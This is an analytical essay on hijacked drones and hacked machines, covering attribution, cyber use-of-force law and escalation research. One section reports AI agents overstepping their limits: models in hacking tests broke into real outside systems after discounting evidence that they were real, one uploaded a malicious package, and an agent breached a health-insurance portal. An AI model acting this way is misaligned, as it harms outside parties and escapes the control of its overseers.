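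The main public evidence is that Lithuania's count of spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad has risen twelvefold. Darius Kuliesius, the deputy head of the country's communications regulator, gave the figures in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) and added that interference with mobile phone networks spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks. In Klaipėda, a port 50 km from Kaliningrad, online bus timetables stop working during the spikes because they depend on GPS. The spikes are good evidence that Russia is reacting to the drones, but they don't show why, because an army defending its ports would switch on its transmitters at the same times as one trying to hit Latvia.

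The Kaliningrad transmitters probably did not divert the drones that hit the oil depot either. Rēzekne is about 350 km from the nearest part of Kaliningrad. At that distance, the Earth's curvature would block the signal unless the drone was more than 5 km up, and strike drones usually fly much lower to avoid radar. Transmitters elsewhere in Russia could have been far closer to the drones' route, but Lithuania's count doesn't include them.

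Russian interference likely caused many of these incursions. The claim that Russia chose to send the drones into NATO countries is plausible but unproven. Regional spoofing is so imprecise that Russian operators are very unlikely to have targeted the depot, though they may have been pleased with where the drones went.

### The apartment block in Galați

On May 29, a drone hit the top floor of an apartment block in Galați, Romania, about 7 km from the Ukrainian border, and exploded, injuring two people. Nobody is known to have hijacked it, but it did more harm than all the stray drones in the Baltic states.

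Two days later, the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 112* (2026) identified the drone as a Geran-2, a Russian one-way attack drone. Investigators had found a partly legible "ГЕРАНЬ 2" on the wreckage, and the parts matched those from six earlier crashes in Romania. Radar had picked up the drone in Ukrainian airspace about 15 minutes before it hit the building. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said 43 Russian drones had been flying toward Romania that night, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 29, 2026* (2026).

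In this case, the machine's origin was good evidence of who had launched it, because Russia builds the Geran-2 for its own forces and this one was flying during a Russian attack. But President Vladimir Putin suggested that it might be Ukrainian and offered to investigate if Romania shared information and perhaps fragments, according to *Putin says it's too early to say if the drone which strayed* (Soldatkin, Kolodyazhnyy and colleagues, 2026). The Romanian defense minister replied that any Russian who doubted the finding could come and collect the serial number, then look for the factory.

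The investigation did not establish whether Russia meant to hit the building. bne IntelliNews' *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block* reports that the Romanian government had to withdraw an early claim of a deliberate attack. President Dan said that Ukrainian air defenses had probably hit the drone near the border town of Reni and knocked it off course. His acting defense minister, Radu Miruță, could not confirm this. In European Pravda's *Romanian government cannot confirm their president's claims that Russian drone was downed* (2026), Miruță said that whether the drone had turned on purpose or lost its connection was "a question we are unable to answer". He blamed Russia anyway, because anyone who launches an armed drone has a duty to control where it goes.

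### NATO's response

NATO treated the Ukrainian drones and the Russian one in much the same way. It scrambled jets, blamed Russia and did not threaten retaliation. After the shootdown over Estonia, Secretary General Mark Rutte called the alliance's response calm and proportionate. He accepted that the drone was Ukrainian, but said "it wouldn't have been there but for Russia's aggression", according to Romania Insider's *NATO’s air defences “effective yet again,” says Mark Rutte*.

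The Herald's *Romania says Russian drone hit apartment block, Nato vows to firm up* (2026) noted that after the drone strike in Galați, Rutte promised to defend "every inch" of allied territory but did not mention the mutual defense clause. Romania's foreign minister said the strike could justify emergency consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty. Romania also asked for faster deliveries of anti-drone equipment, according to the Associated Press's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* (2026).

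The allies met again on August 12, after further airspace violations in Poland and Romania. NATO (2026) said afterward that Russia bore "full responsibility" and was showing an "increasing tolerance for risk". The alliance announced no new aircraft or air defenses, and no member invoked Article 4, according to Großwald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence of Russia's Increasing*.

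Rutte's argument holds whether Russia steered the drone over Estonia on purpose, diverted it by accident or had nothing to do with its navigation, because Ukraine would not have launched it if Russia had not invaded. The allies could therefore use it to agree on whom to blame before they knew what had happened. But the argument would also hold if a Ukrainian programming error had sent the drone off course, so it does not show who commanded the drone, and it does not settle whether Russia is legally responsible.

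### An example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how evidence should change an investigator's mind. Suppose a drone crashes into an oil depot in a neighboring country. Before seeing any evidence, the investigator assigns a probability of 0.2 that the drone's owner attacked the depot deliberately, 0.3 that someone else diverted the drone, and 0.5 that it malfunctioned.

The wreckage shows who built the drone, but it would be the same under all three explanations, so it doesn't change how likely each one is.

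Then a monitoring station reports that it recorded GPS spoofing near the route. Suppose the chance of such a recording is 0.9 if someone diverted the drone, and 0.2 under each of the other explanations. Bayes' rule is to multiply each probability by the matching chance, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. For diversion, that gives

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

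| | Deliberate attack | Diversion | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After examining the wreckage | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After recording spoofing, if spoofing is rare | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| After recording spoofing, if spoofing is almost constant | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The last row changes the chance that a station records spoofing on the day of a crash caused by attack or malfunction, from 0.2 to 0.8. Kuliesius called the interference around Kaliningrad "permanent", and if spoofing is nearly constant, a station will probably record it even when the drone simply broke down. The recording then raises the probability of diversion only from 0.30 to 0.33, because more frequent Russian spoofing makes any one recording weaker evidence about a particular crash.

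Investigators can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. If a second station records the same signal, applying the original chances again would wrongly raise the probability of diversion to 0.90. The second recording confirms that the signal existed but adds almost nothing about whether the drone followed it. The drone's own log would be much better evidence. If the drone's calculated position had drifted from its true position in the way the false signal would cause, malfunction would become very unlikely.

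The recording also doesn't show intent. Suppose the original 0.30 probability of diversion was made up of a 0.10 probability that someone wanted to hit the neighbor and a 0.20 probability that someone was only protecting a port. Spoofing is equally likely in both cases, so the probabilities rise to 0.22 and 0.44, and the port's defender is still twice as likely as the deliberate attacker.

### When an AI agent acts on its own

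When an AI agent causes harm, there may be nobody who wanted it. Investigators therefore may not be able to rely on their usual assumption that if they find the person who commanded a machine, they can work out what that person wanted.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

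In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

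None of these breaches is known to have moved a machine. But if a similar agent had entered a water utility's network and opened a valve, the utility's engineers would have seen a competent intruder in critical infrastructure, which usually suggests a hostile state. Even if they had traced the connection to an American AI company, they could have mistaken a test ordered by the company's staff for a deliberate attack.

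The intent of the people and that of the model then have to be considered separately. The people who set up the test intended a simulated break-in. The model tried to break into the system it encountered, despite evidence that the system was real. The model's behavior seems reckless, but a government deciding how to respond mainly wants to know whether the people in charge planned the harm or would allow it again. The model's instructions and activity records can help answer that, and the company normally holds them. Asking the model why it acted is less useful because its explanation may be inaccurate.

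A state that used an AI agent to damage a factory could also use the known cases as an excuse, claiming that the agent had escaped from a test. After 2026, that claim would not be absurd. Investigators could check it against the agent's behavior, since an agent that reached a plant by accident would be unlikely to know the layout in advance or to attack at the start of an invasion.

### Impossible, or slower?

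Attribution remains possible despite hijacking. Ukraine confirmed within three days that the drones at the oil depot were its own, investigators identified the Geran-2 in two days, and France named its suspects in the freezer attack within a month. Deciding who intended what takes much longer, but hijacking isn't always the reason. Nobody is known to have hijacked the drone in Galați, yet its intended target was still in dispute after investigators had identified the model.

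It is more accurate to say that hijacking makes attribution slower and harder to prove in public. *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals* (Antonov, 2026) reported that on May 28, Russia's foreign ministry challenged European governments to "present at least some evidence" that Moscow was interfering with GPS. Lithuania had not explained how it measured the range of the transmitters in Kaliningrad. Governments may have good reasons to withhold such evidence, because publishing recordings would help Russia work out where the receivers are and what they can detect. But outsiders then have to decide which government to believe without seeing the evidence.

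After the depot strike, pro-Kremlin channels falsely reported that a drone had hit a passenger train and that at least five people had died. DFRLab examined 2,496 mentions of the crash in languages other than Russian and Latvian, and found that 45.6% drew on Russian sources, were hostile to Ukraine or NATO, or both. These stories did not reach mainstream audiences in NATO countries but spread more widely in Latin America and Africa. Latvia's allies therefore mostly believed its account without seeing proof, but countries whose votes it needs at the United Nations may not.

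An attack can also have political consequences before there is evidence of who was responsible. Latvia's defense minister resigned three days after the depot strike, and the prime minister followed within days, while the government was still arguing about why it had failed to shoot the drones down. If someone did divert the drones, they helped bring down the government.

The known cases probably make attribution look easier than it is, because a hijacking that everyone blamed on the machine's owner or a technical fault would not be listed as a hijacking. Investigators also had unusual help in the Baltic incidents, because the drones' owner was on good terms with the countries the drones hit and quickly admitted that the drones were its own.

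A hostile owner's denial would be much weaker evidence. Its government would be about equally likely to say that someone else had taken control whether it was guilty or innocent, so the denial should barely change anyone's mind. If a third party really did steer a Russian drone into a Romanian apartment block, Russia's government could tell the truth and hardly anyone in NATO would believe it.

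## When does a hack count as an armed attack?

A country can lawfully answer a hack with bombs only if the hack was an armed attack or the UN Security Council gives permission. In a 2019 statement collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence*, France wrote that no state had ever called a cyberattack against itself an armed attack. The category still limits what a government may order after a hijacked machine kills people.

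### Two thresholds in the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Most governments treat an armed attack as an especially grave use of force, so a hack can be an illegal use of force without giving the victim a right to respond with force.

The distinction between a use of force and an armed attack comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for arming and training rebels. The court ruled that doing so was a use of force, but that supplying rebels with weapons is not in itself an armed attack. It distinguished armed attacks from lesser force by their "scale and effects".

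ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes how a victim of force short of an armed attack can respond. The victim can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as sanctions. It can also take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but are allowed in order to make the offender comply with the law. Most lawyers think countermeasures can't include force.

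The United States rejects the gap between the thresholds and holds that any illegal use of force can justify a forcible response, as long as the response is necessary and proportionate. This lets the victim of a small raid defend itself. Finland argues for keeping the gap because the Charter exists to prevent escalation. Finland has the better argument on hacking, since a government may need weeks to find out who attacked it.

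### The Tallinn Manual and Schmitt's factors

After cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, NATO governments had no ready answer to whether hacking could be an armed attack. A NATO-affiliated research center in Tallinn asked a group of experts to answer the question. They published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and a second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. Many governments have adopted the manuals' approach, although neither edition is a treaty.

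Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The ICJ had used "scale and effects" only to identify armed attacks, so the experts extended the test to the lower threshold for a use of force.

Michael Schmitt, the law professor who directed the project, had proposed six factors for judging such cases in 1999. He lists them in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*:

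- Severity: how much harm the operation does.
- Immediacy: how soon the harm follows.
- Directness: how few steps lie between the operation and the harm.
- Invasiveness: how far the operation intrudes into the other state's systems.
- Measurability: how clearly anyone can identify and count the effects.
- Presumptive legitimacy: whether international law generally permits that kind of act, as it does propaganda.

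The experts added others, including the operation's military character, the state's involvement and the nature of the target.

The factors have no set weights, and the Dutch government calls them indications, not binding criteria, so two lawyers could agree on every factor and still disagree about the result. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (Watcharaporn, 2026) treats the test as a matter of degree. That describes the assessment well, but the government eventually needs a yes-or-no answer on whether it has a right of self-defense.

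### Why physical damage is the easy case

Governments agree that the choice of weapon doesn't matter. If a hacker ruptures the chemical tank and kills 30 workers, the law treats the deaths as if a bomb had caused them. The standard examples in the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) include opening a dam and crashing planes by interfering with air traffic control. Israel's example is reprogramming a railroad's controls so that trains collide.

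Experts can disagree about whether a hack is an armed attack even when it causes physical damage. Some of the experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual* thought that Stuxnet's destruction of centrifuges was an armed attack, while others did not. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, write that no cyberattack has yet amounted even to a use of force. That is hard to accept, because few lawyers would hesitate to call it a use of force if saboteurs had destroyed 1,000 centrifuges with explosives. But Hurel and Mott are right that states do not agree on where the threshold lies.

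### What lawyers dispute

A hacker who opens a city's circuit breakers can cause the same blackout as a missile that wrecks a substation, without breaking anything. The hack is just as grave as the missile strike if the blackout is what makes the strike grave, but it may not be an armed attack at all if the physical damage is what matters. The Tallinn Manual experts disagreed on this question. Schmitt originally thought an armed attack required physical damage or injury, but he has since changed his mind.

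Another dispute is whether many small attacks can add up to an armed attack. France and Singapore say they can if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, in a case between Iran and the United States, the ICJ found that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, even when taken together. It did not rule out adding incidents up in other cases.

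A lawyer can treat the October freezer attack as a single operation because it hit about 700 sites in one night. Counting the November attacks as part of the same operation would require evidence that the attackers were the same or worked together. France has blamed Iran only for the October attack.

A hack may be a direct use of force even if the harm comes much later. *Elements of use of force* explains that directness means a lack of intermediate steps, however much time passes, and notes that some of the worst effects of nuclear weapons are delayed. Sabotage that makes brakes fail a month later could therefore qualify. The case for directness is weaker if a hacker deletes a factory's inspection records, a manager then decides to ship untested brakes, and a mechanic misses the fault. New Zealand also counts consequences that the attacker intended or should reasonably have expected. But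 a long delay makes self-defense harder to justify, because the attack may be over by the time anybody discovers it.

The hardest dispute is over access that an intruder has gained but not used. Under most published positions, an intruder who can open a valve but hasn't done so has not yet used force. France is a partial exception, because it says that penetrating military systems to weaken French defenses could be a use of force.

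The victim may also be able to act before an imminent attack. Australia would allow this when the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Germany rules out strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet begun to attack. These positions are hard to apply to a hidden program that can act within a second, because the last chance to stop it may come months before anyone decides to use it.

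Wilson and Donnelly would change the test so that malicious code in the navigation software of an armed drone swarm counts as an act of war, whether or not it causes harm, because of the target and the intruder's intent. This would allow a state to act before the swarm hits a school. However, the same access can be used for spying or sabotage, and the victim often can't tell which one the intruder intends, so it would be dangerous to treat every such intrusion as an act of war.

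### Where governments stand

The statements below from the Cyber Law Toolkit show how much governments differ, including on attacks by groups with no state behind them.

| State | Can a hack without death or physical damage be an armed attack? | Can a group without state backing commit one? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes, if the economic damage is considerable | No, apart from an exceptional "quasi-State" such as ISIS |
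| Singapore (2021) | Yes, in limited cases such as a long outage of critical infrastructure | Doesn't say |
| Italy (2021) | Yes, if it disrupts critical infrastructure on a comparable scale | Yes |
| Netherlands (2019) | No international consensus | Yes |
| Finland (2020) | No, though economic collapse needs further thought | No |
| Germany (2021) | Not spelled out; lists destruction, injury and death as relevant | Yes |
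| Brazil (2021) | Doesn't say | No |
| United States (2021) | Not spelled out | Yes |

More governments have taken a position since then. By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had done so, according to a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the research center in Tallinn, as reported by ComplexDiscovery. Seventeen had published their own positions, and ten were covered only by a joint EU declaration of November 2024. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia plans to revise its own. Most still distinguish an armed attack from lesser force, but the United States still does not.

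### NATO and Article 5

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member is considered an attack on all. Each ally must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. The allies declared in 2014 that cyber defense was part of collective defense. They added in 2021 that significant malicious cyber activities could, taken together, amount to an armed attack in certain circumstances.

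NATO decides case by case whether a hack counts as an armed attack and has published no list of attacks that would qualify. Kasper and Veersalu think the national positions could be the basis for a common one, but the alliance has not formally agreed on one. In July 2026, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's cyber activities "a threat to Allied security", a phrase that doesn't trigger Article 5.

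BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти, чи буде активовано статтю 5 у разі гібридної атаки* reports that in September, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte declined to say whether Article 5 would apply to an attack that was not clear-cut. The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that he did say NATO had a variety of ways to respond. His refusal to say where the threshold lies makes it harder for an attacker to stop just below it, but also means an attacker could cross it by mistake.

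### Spoiled food, a blackout and a fleet of cars

The October freezer attack quickly and directly caused physical damage, including spoiled food and fires, and France blames a state for it. These facts support calling it a minor use of force. So does Norway's position that destroying stockpiles of Covid-19 vaccines could be a use of force. The November attack on France's blood service would have been a stronger case if it had succeeded, because frozen plasma is more like vaccines than frozen food is.

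Almost no lawyer would call the October attack an armed attack, because it killed nobody and did limited damage. Even at €30 million, the losses were about 0.001% of France's annual economic output of roughly €3 trillion, well short of the "considerable" damage in France's definition. Lawyers who follow the American view would find it harder to reach that conclusion, because if they accept that the attack was a use of force, they must also accept that it could trigger self-defense.

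Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot called it "a major infringement of the nation's interests", Xinhua reported. France summoned Iran's ambassador and promised EU sanctions, steps a state can take without having suffered an armed attack. Iran would struggle to argue that hacking can never be a use of force, because its armed forces said in 2020 that cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage are one.

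Suppose that hackers working for a state cut a city's power for a day by opening circuit breakers, without damaging any equipment. Under Norway's position, severe disruption of a power grid could be a use of force, but this outage is probably not an armed attack. Even Singapore, which takes a broad view, gives a "sustained and long-term outage" as its example. If 40 people die because their medical equipment or heating stops, the case for calling it an armed attack becomes much stronger. Germany explicitly counts indirect deaths. A lawyer for the attacker would reply that hospitals should have had working generators and that the deaths depended on too many other failures.

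The hypothetical driverless fleet is the easiest case to classify. Suppose a state's hackers send a false order to 1,000 moving taxis in another country, and 40 people die in the crashes. This is close to the plane and train examples that governments already give, and most governments would call it an armed attack.

If one person died instead of 40, lawyers would disagree about whether the hack was an armed attack. Switzerland says there are no binding guidelines for how much harm is enough. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough, but that reasoning may not extend to the death of a taxi passenger. Lawyers would also disagree if the hackers were criminals with no state behind them. Brazil would call the crashes a serious crime, while the United States might claim a right of self-defense against the hackers.

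Even after a clear armed attack, a state may use force to defend itself but not to take revenge, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. O'Meara's *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (2025) covers these two requirements. If the taxi company locks the hackers out after ten minutes and no further attack is coming, bombing the hackers' office looks like retaliation. The United States says that before using force, states should consider whether cyber defenses would be enough.

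### When state A diverts state B's drone into state C

If state A's army deliberately steers state B's drone into an oil depot in state C, A is using force against C, just as if it had fired its own missile. B built, owned and launched the drone, but did not direct it at C.

The case is less clear if A was only protecting a port with false satellite signals, one possible explanation for the Baltic incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can use force in self-defence against a country that did not mean to hit it. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ gave weight to the fact that a long-range missile could not have been aimed at the particular ship it struck. A's lawyers could argue that regional spoofing cannot be aimed at a particular drone either. C's lawyers could answer that A knew the drones were landing in C and kept transmitting, an argument that gets stronger with each crash.

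| What happened | Who used force against C? | What C may do to A | What C may do to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steered the drone into C on purpose | A | Self-defense if the attack was grave enough; otherwise countermeasures and a claim for compensation | Ask for records and help |
| A diverted the drone without meaning to hit C | Disputed | Countermeasures if A broke a duty to C; force would be hard to justify | Ask for help; claim compensation if B was careless |
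| The drone malfunctioned | Probably nobody | Nothing | Protest; claim compensation if B was careless |
| B aimed at C and falsely blamed A | B | Nothing | Self-defense if the attack was grave enough; otherwise countermeasures |

In every row, C may generally shoot down an armed drone over its own territory without first finding out who is steering it, but C needs much better evidence before it bombs a transmitter in A.

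B may still be to blame. A state can excuse a breach by showing that an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible, but not if it took on the risk. B has a good excuse on the first night of spoofing, but after ten of its drones have crashed in C, it can no longer call an eleventh crash unforeseen, and it may have a duty to C to choose a safer route.

The attacker could also work through a civilian server in B, for instance to turn a company's cargo drones on C. Most NATO members think B has a binding duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for such an attack, according to ComplexDiscovery. The United Kingdom and the United States don't yet accept that this duty is binding in cyberspace.

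If B does nothing wrong, C can't take countermeasures against it. C could still plead necessity, arguing that breaking into the server was the only way to stop a grave and imminent danger. This plea is narrow, but it is meant for emergencies like stopping drones that are about to hit people.

### Which hackers count as the state, and how much proof is enough?

A state is responsible for what its army and intelligence agencies do, and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Watcharaporn uses the researcher Tim Maurer's three categories of relationship between states and hackers. A state may delegate an attack to hackers it tightly controls, encourage and loosely guide a friendly group, or tolerate hackers who serve its interests.

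If a state delegates an attack to hackers, the attack counts as the state's own. Loose guidance probably isn't enough, because in the Nicaragua case the ICJ required "effective control" over the operations in question and didn't hold the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. The state may still be responsible for the help it gave. France says that financing or training hackers to attack France could itself be a use of force. A state that merely tolerates hackers may be breaching its duty to stop them, but that doesn't make it responsible for the attack as its own.

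International law has no agreed numerical standard of proof. The Netherlands wants a state to be "sufficiently certain" where an attack came from and who was behind it before using force in self-defense. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the probability that someone had deliberately diverted the drone into the neighbor was only 22%, even after a station had recorded spoofing, which would be enough to justify an investigation but not an airstrike.

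The ICJ has been strict about evidence of who carried out an attack. In 1988, a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched known Iranian mines. In *Oil Platforms*, the court called the evidence of Iran's responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defense. Serial numbers from a hijacked drone would be even weaker evidence of who attacked.

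A state has no general duty to publish its evidence, but it must report any use of self-defense to the Security Council, where a claim without evidence is unlikely to persuade many governments.

### When is a factory or fleet a lawful target?

Once states are at war, a separate set of rules governs what they may attack, no matter who started the war. An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from what the object is, where it is, or how its owner uses it or intends to use it.

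A factory that builds army drones is a lawful target, but one that builds only family cars is not, unless there is good evidence that its owner will convert it to military production. A taxi that carries ammunition to the front is also a lawful target, but shared ownership alone doesn't make the company's other taxis lawful targets.

The fleet back end is harder to classify because civilians and soldiers may share it. Suppose it controls 4,000 taxis and the army uses 40 of them to carry ammunition. Many lawyers would treat the back end as a lawful target, but the attacker still has to weigh the expected harm to civilians and take feasible steps to reduce it. The attacker should stop only the 40 taxis if it can, and making all 4,000 crash would be plainly illegal.

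These rules mainly restrict "attacks". For hacking, NATO members define an attack as an operation reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. A hacker's order that makes every civilian taxi park safely may therefore not be an attack, though lawyers disagree about how much loss of function counts as damage and whether deleting civilian data can be an attack.

Hijacking can turn a protected object into a lawful target. If an army takes over a civilian taxi and drives it at a checkpoint, the soldiers there may shoot at it, even though its owner has done nothing wrong. Any passengers are still civilians, and the soldiers must take them into account if they know or should know that anyone is inside. The army that hijacked the taxi has put those passengers in danger and may also have broken the rule against killing enemies by posing as a protected civilian.

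## Does blurring cyber and kinetic conflict make escalation more likely?

A government with a legal right to use force doesn't have to use it, and governments have almost never responded to a hack with bombs. Researchers disagree about whether this restraint would last if hackers began killing people.

Much of the disagreement is about a firebreak, a widely recognized line between kinds of conflict that helps keep one from escalating into the next. The best-known one separates nuclear weapons from all others. If leaders see hacking as a distinct and milder kind of conflict, a similar line separates hacking from shooting. A hacker who hijacks a taxi and runs someone over blurs that line by killing a person using only commands.

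### The case for restraint

The restraint view starts from the claim that hacking achieves little by itself. The political scientist Thomas Rid denied that any known cyberattack amounted to war, and in 2013 Erik Gartzke, also a political scientist, argued that hacking has little power to force concessions and is unlikely to lead to conquest. In Watcharaporn's summary, Gartzke compares hacking to an artillery barrage, which clears the enemy's trenches but still needs infantry to take them. Watcharaporn's own example is Israel's 2007 air raid on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Israeli cyber units made Syrian radar show a clear sky, but aircraft still had to destroy the reactor.

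*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) gives four reasons why a hacked government is unlikely to hit back harder. It may be unable to hack into a worthwhile target when it wants to retaliate. Even with access, it can't be sure what effect its attack will have, and the effect is often small. Using the access may also expose secrets that it would rather keep for spying. Finally, if the original hack did little damage, the government has less reason to respond with military force.

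The record suggests that hacking rarely leads to serious escalation. In a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, most of the exchanges that did escalate stayed at a low level, with replies close in severity to the original incident. Researchers found only two cases of states using physical force in response to hacking: American drone strikes on Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither response widened the conflict, but neither target was a state that could hit back very hard.

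However, the hacks in this record broke very little, and two of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons depend on that. They argue that governments won't answer with bombs because hacking can't do much damage, but an attacker who crashed 1,000 taxis would do a lot. Access and secrecy would still be problems, but they mainly limit retaliation by hacking, and a government with an air force could retaliate in other ways.

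### Hacking instead of shooting

Hacking might even prevent violence by giving leaders another way to respond to an attack. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump called off airstrikes, and the United States instead carried out two covert cyber operations against Iranian military targets. Valeriano and Jensen (2019) presented this as an alternative to both killing people and backing down in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*. That November, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) used simulations and surveys to argue that cyber operations are a valuable "offramp" in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*.

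Some of the evidence on whether cyber operations lead to escalation comes from a crisis game and a survey of 800 people recruited online. According to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an offensive cyber operation. In the game, players representing China's leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt's *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (2024) later used an experimental wargame to test whether cyber operations can have that effect.

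The game and survey show that people can be cautious about hacking, but not that hacking calms a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns that an operation meant to defuse a crisis could escalate it, and that policymakers have no direct experience to guide them. For an operation to have a calming effect, the other side has to notice it, work out who did it and read it as restraint. In slides published by NSI (2018), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider reported no evidence from wargames that cyber operations send effective signals. Players had trouble linking an action to its effect.

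The Iranian example also looks weaker with hindsight. Six months after the cyber operations, the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in a drone strike, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops. The cyber operations didn't cause these attacks, but at best they only delayed a military exchange.

### Does the public treat a hack differently?

Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested the firebreak on almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labor market. As they explain in Good Authority, each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The researchers varied whether the attackers used hacking, airstrikes or nuclear weapons, and how much harm the attack caused. Participants then said what kinds of retaliation they would support.

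When the attack killed thousands of Americans, the share willing to retaliate with airstrikes was:

| How the attackers killed thousands | Support for airstrikes in return |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

The death toll was the same in each version, so the means of attack mattered. Kreps and Schneider suggest this may be because people can't imagine a hack on the scale of September 11, doubt that anyone can identify the hacker, or find hacking less frightening than bombs. Their full paper, *Escalation Firebreaks*, appeared in 2019.

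The 13-point gap is imprecise. NSI's slides list nine versions of the scenario. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 120 read each version, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 1 to 25 points. The general finding is more reliable than this figure because it draws on all the comparisons.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, got a different result when the attack killed people. In October 2018, they ran an experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. All but a control group watched a realistic television news report of a terrorist attack, which the reporter described as either a cyberattack or a conventional one. In the lethal versions, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the others, they stole tens of millions of dollars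 from passengers' credit cards.

Participants then rated their support for cyber or missile strikes on military or civilian targets from 1 to 6. Support was about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional one. After the cyberattack that killed seven people, support was about as high as after the lethal conventional attack, so the firebreak apparently did not hold.

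### Why the surveys disagree

The experiments differed in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Kreps and Schneider's figures are for airstrikes alone, while Shandler and colleagues averaged support for missile strikes and cyber strikes. Someone who wants revenge but opposes bombing can choose a cyber strike, which raises the average. Shandler and colleagues' participants also watched a news report instead of reading a description. If people take hacking less seriously because they can't picture the victims, a convincing report of a train wreck should largely correct that.

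Nationality probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, and taking it into account makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Most of the differences that Shandler and colleagues found came from British and Israeli participants. The Americans' support for retaliation hardly varied between versions, even when the hackers only stole money, but Americans in the other study did make a distinction.

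Other studies have also found that deaths matter. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties greatly increased support for airstrikes after a cyberattack. *Responding to Uncertainty*, an article by Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, notes that researchers still don't clearly understand why people discount cyberattacks.

The train experiment is the closer match for hijacked machines, because a crashed car or a burning factory produces images that a corrupted database doesn't. A government that expects little public anger over a deadly hack because it was "only cyber" would be relying on one survey when another contradicts it. But public anger doesn't determine what a government does. Kreps and Schneider cite wargames in which American decision-makers ignored cyberattacks more often than they responded with military force.

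### What future officers would do

In the most informative newer experiment, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who may have to make some of these decisions. "Gray zone" refers to hostile acts kept below the level that would be treated as war.

Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. It was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Cadets then chose a response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

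After a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose a response that the researchers classed as escalation, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers classified the answers, so it is weaker evidence against the restraint view than it first appears. They counted physical force as escalation after a cyberattack but as a reply in kind after an armed one. When the armed attack came from Iran's army, the cadets could not escalate because the list of responses included nothing more severe.

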